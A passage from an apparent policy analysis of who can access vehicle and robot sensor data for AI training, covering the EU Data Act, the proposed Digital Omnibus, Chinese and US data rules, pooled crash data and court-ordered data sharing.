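The first two rows contain what a developer needs to train a model by imitation. The third row could also help a rival study the manufacturer's software. The software's commands are off limits, but the steering angle still shows what the car did while the software was driving.

The guidance is not binding and covers only vehicles. Under its reasoning, a warehouse that rents a robot could probably claim the robot's camera images and joint positions, but not the grasps the robot planned.

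The Act does little to open up data from machines that companies run for themselves. A robotaxi operator that owns its cars, or a laboratory that teleoperates its own robots, is both user and data holder, so no separate owner can ask for the recordings. Third parties also have no right to data from tests of products not yet on the market, unless a contract allows it. The Act therefore affects Tesla, which sells cars to the public, much more than a company like Waymo.

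Two other limits protect the data holder. Nobody may use the data to develop a competing connected product, but developing a related service is allowed. Companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers because they control major digital platforms can't receive data through a user's request. Alphabet and Amazon are gatekeepers, so this appears to exclude Waymo and Zoox, although they can still get data through voluntary agreements with carmakers.

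### Can a fleet owner send its recordings to a rival?

Suppose a delivery company in the EU owns a fleet of vans and wants to send their camera recordings to a developer whose driving software competes with the van maker's own. The company is clearly a user under the Data Act, and the Commission's guidance counts the images as raw data. According to JD Supra's *European Commission clarifies key concepts of the Data Act in updated FAQs*, the Commission also says that applying privacy technology doesn't turn raw data into derived data. The van maker therefore can't avoid the request just by blurring faces.

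The delivery company can claim only recordings that the van maker keeps or could easily retrieve. If the vans keep recordings of 1 mile in 450, as estimated for Momenta, the fleet would supply about 1,480 hours a year, a little less than the 1,727 hours in NVIDIA's public dataset. But the van maker's software would have selected those hours from 667,000 hours of driving. Driving that many hours with a test fleet, at $47.50 an hour, would cost about $32 million. The request could therefore save the developer a lot of money if the software chose the clips well.

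Under privacy law, the delivery company needs a legal basis for obtaining personal data and has to inform its drivers. The developer needs its own legal basis for training on the images. It can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so it would probably have to rely on a legitimate interest in the data and reduce the privacy risk by blurring faces and license plates.

The van maker could also argue that the recordings contain trade secrets. It may demand confidentiality measures and withhold the secret data if the other side doesn't agree to them. Once the measures are in place, it can refuse only if it shows that serious economic damage is still highly likely. A street scene is hard to present as a secret, although the choice of which scenes to save might reveal something about the van maker's methods.

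The answer then depends on what the developer wants to build:

| Planned product | Can the developer use the recordings? |
|---|---|
| Driving software for the same vans | Yes, as a related service |
| A van that competes with them | No |
| Driving software for another maker's competing van | Unclear |
| A robotaxi | Perhaps, if it doesn't compete with vans for customers |
| Any of these, if the developer belongs to a gatekeeper | No |

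The third case matters most for companies such as Wayve, which sell software to many carmakers. Software can be a related service, but here it would also be part of a competing product. Under the Act, products compete if customers see them as substitutes, but the Act doesn't deal directly with software that would go into both.

The developer may have to pay the van maker reasonable compensation, which can include a margin that takes account of the cost of collecting the data. Small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research organizations pay no more than the direct cost of supplying the data.

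### What the Digital Omnibus could change

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Data Act and several other laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament was expected to agree on one in February. The Data Act's original rules on user access therefore still applied in early December 2026. The omnibus that took effect in July 2026 was a separate law on AI.

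The main dispute over machine data concerns trade secrets. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would let a holder of trade secrets refuse to disclose them if it showed a high risk that they would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection. The holder would not also have to prove serious economic damage. A European carmaker might then find it easier to refuse data to a fleet owner that wanted to send it to Momenta.

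Germany, France, Italy and several other countries pushed for stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2026) demanded that the Data Act exclude trade secrets altogether. But the Czech government objected, in comments to the Council of the EU, that the June draft would make the exemptions widely applicable and undermine the law's main principles. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would also keep refusal as a last resort.

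The member states also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl reports that under their position, a company could rely on its legitimate interest even if it did not replace names and other identifiers, although people could object. That would remove some of the legal doubt about street recordings, both for a newcomer that receives them and for a leader that already has millions of hours.

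### China and the United States

China regulates the storage and transfer of vehicle data more than competition over it. Rules in force since October 2021 classify some vehicle data as "important data", including video of faces or license plates outside the car and location data from sensitive areas such as military sites. Companies must store this data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. A 2022 notice treats recording road images, coordinates and lidar readings as surveying, so foreign companies must work with a licensed Chinese firm.

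China's privacy law also lets people ask a company to transfer their personal information, under conditions set by the government. This does not give a fleet owner a general right to send its cars' sensor recordings to another developer. Chinese electric cars report their condition to government monitoring platforms, but these reports help officials supervise the cars and do not help rivals train their software.

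Since 2021, the federal road-safety agency in the United States has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and driver assistance. The reports give the place, speed, injuries and a short description, and companies can ask to keep parts of them confidential. Researchers use the reports to compare crash rates, but they don't contain the sensor recordings a developer would need for training. The agency can demand video for an investigation without giving it to competitors.

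Some American rights are narrower than the European ones. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that gives owners and independent repair shops access to the mechanical data that cars transmit. The law is about repairs, so it offers little to a developer who wants camera images.

Otherwise, American customers have to negotiate. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure advises businesses that use robots to claim ownership of everything the machines record on their sites, and to prohibit the use of those recordings to improve robots elsewhere unless they grant a limited, revocable license. A port or a large pipeline company might win such terms, but a small warehouse has much less bargaining power. If many customers succeeded, manufacturers would lose the right to pool recordings, which was the most valuable right in the example of the five carmakers.

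### Borders and local advantage

Export limits help companies that already train their models in the country where they collect data. In January 2025, Elon Musk said China would not let Tesla send training video abroad and the US government would not let it train its software in China. Tesla's global fleet was therefore less useful in China than its size suggested. Tesla partly worked around these limits by using public internet videos of Chinese streets in its simulations.

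A local rule may protect domestic companies less if a foreign developer needs little local data. The 500 hours of American driving that Wayve needed would cost about $24,000 at the test-fleet rate. Setting up computers and engineers inside the country would cost more, and American limits on exporting advanced chips make that harder in China.

The United States restricts data flows too. Since April 2025, federal rules have limited transfers to China and several other countries of large amounts of sensitive data, including the precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices. Another rule bars software linked to China or Russia from driving cars without constant human supervision, starting with model year 2027. This second rule protects Waymo and Tesla from Momenta in the American market, no matter how good Momenta's data is.

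Similar limits are reaching robots. The think tank describes a Senate bill from March 2026 that would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The think tank objects that an American-built robot could still run a foreign model or send its recordings abroad. If the bill passed, American robot makers would have federal sites and the recordings made there to themselves, but much the same data could still go abroad.

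### Access through users

The Data Act helps small software firms, insurers and repair shops most, because they can build services without making a competing machine. It could also help researchers check a manufacturer's safety claims. A university could ask 1,000 car owners for their driving data and count how often drivers brake or steer while driver assistance is on. The researchers could not tell from the data why each driver took over, but they would no longer have to rely on the manufacturer's summary.

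This route would be slow for a developer that wants to train a driving model. The developer would have to recruit owners one by one or find large fleets, then convert recordings from different cameras into a common format. Intermediaries could do some of this work. The Act allows them to combine data from many users, as long as the users stay in control.

Access rights should only slightly weaken the incentive to collect data as long as the ban on competing products holds. They could still affect how manufacturers design cars, because others can't obtain data that a car deletes immediately. But a manufacturer can't use this loophole for recordings it wants to train on, because it has to retrieve them. Small start-ups are better protected because the Act generally exempts small manufacturers from the duty to share.

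### Pooling dangerous cases

Regulators could instead ask companies to share only the situations that cause crashes. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would have come up about 1,000 times for Tesla's fleet, about 27 times in Waymo's rider-only driving, and probably never for a newcomer. If Tesla and Waymo each contributed 20 examples, the newcomer would have 40, Waymo 47 and Tesla 1,020. The newcomer could then train and test on a danger its own vehicles had probably never encountered, while Tesla would keep most of its lead.

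The pool could contain simplified scene descriptions instead of video. Descriptions like those in Waymo's scaling study show no faces and work with any set of cameras. The Data Act treats detected objects as derived data, which access through users leaves out, so the pool could supply them. However, developers would still need images to teach a car to recognize unusual objects.

There are precedents for sharing machine data. American airlines share confidential safety data through a program run with the Federal Aviation Administration. In Britain, the University of Warwick helped set up Safety Pool, a database of driving scenarios that outside organizations can use to test automated vehicles. Germany's law on driverless cars lets the vehicle authority give researchers non-personal operating data, such as speed and position, but not full sensor recordings.

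Small developers and researchers would gain most from a shared pool of near-crash data. The leading companies would give more than they received, and they might fear that lawyers would use their contributions against them after a crash. They might stay out of a voluntary pool, as Tong and Manea's model suggests. A regulator could make contributions a condition of a driverless permit and bar their use in advertising and lawsuits. Since companies must study their own near-crashes anyway, having to share a limited number would do little to discourage collection. But if the duty applied only to near-crashes a company had found, the company might search for them less thoroughly.

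### Sharing by court order

In September 2025, a US court ordered a much larger company, Google, to share data. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those contracts also brought Google data. It received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and it used records of what people clicked to improve its results.

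Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how people use search, with privacy safeguards, but he did not require it to share its advertising data. In December 2025, he added details, including a one-year limit on default contracts. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeal in February, more than five years after the government sued.

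A court could not impose the same order on Tesla or Waymo without proof that the company had broken competition law, and the remedy would have to fit that violation. That requirement protects the incentive to collect data, because a company that built its lead lawfully would not have to share its recordings. The recordings would also be harder to use than search data, because they depend on the cameras of the car that made them, whereas any search engine can use a list of web addresses. The most useful recordings would probably be those of moments when drivers took over.

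A single transfer could also lose its value quickly. Suppose a leader has 100 units of data, an entrant has 10, and the entrant receives a copy of all the leader's data. Afterwards, the leader collects 20 units a year and the entrant collects 2. The table compares a case where recordings keep their value with one where they lose half of it every three years.

| Years after the transfer | Leader's data as a multiple of entrant's, no aging | Entrant's extra error, α = 0.3 | Multiple with a three-year half-life | Extra error with a three-year half-life, α = 0.3 |
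|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | None | 0.9 | None |
| 5 | 1.7 | 17% | 2.2 | 27% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 28% | 4.7 | 59% |

Without the transfer, the leader would have ten times as much data throughout, and the entrant's error would stay twice as high. Even a single copy of the leader's data would therefore help the entrant for years, particularly if the recordings show rare situations and are slow to become outdated. Regular deliveries would help for longer, but they would give both companies less reason to collect data, because the leader would lose its exclusive use of each new recording and the entrant could wait for the next delivery instead of building a fleet.
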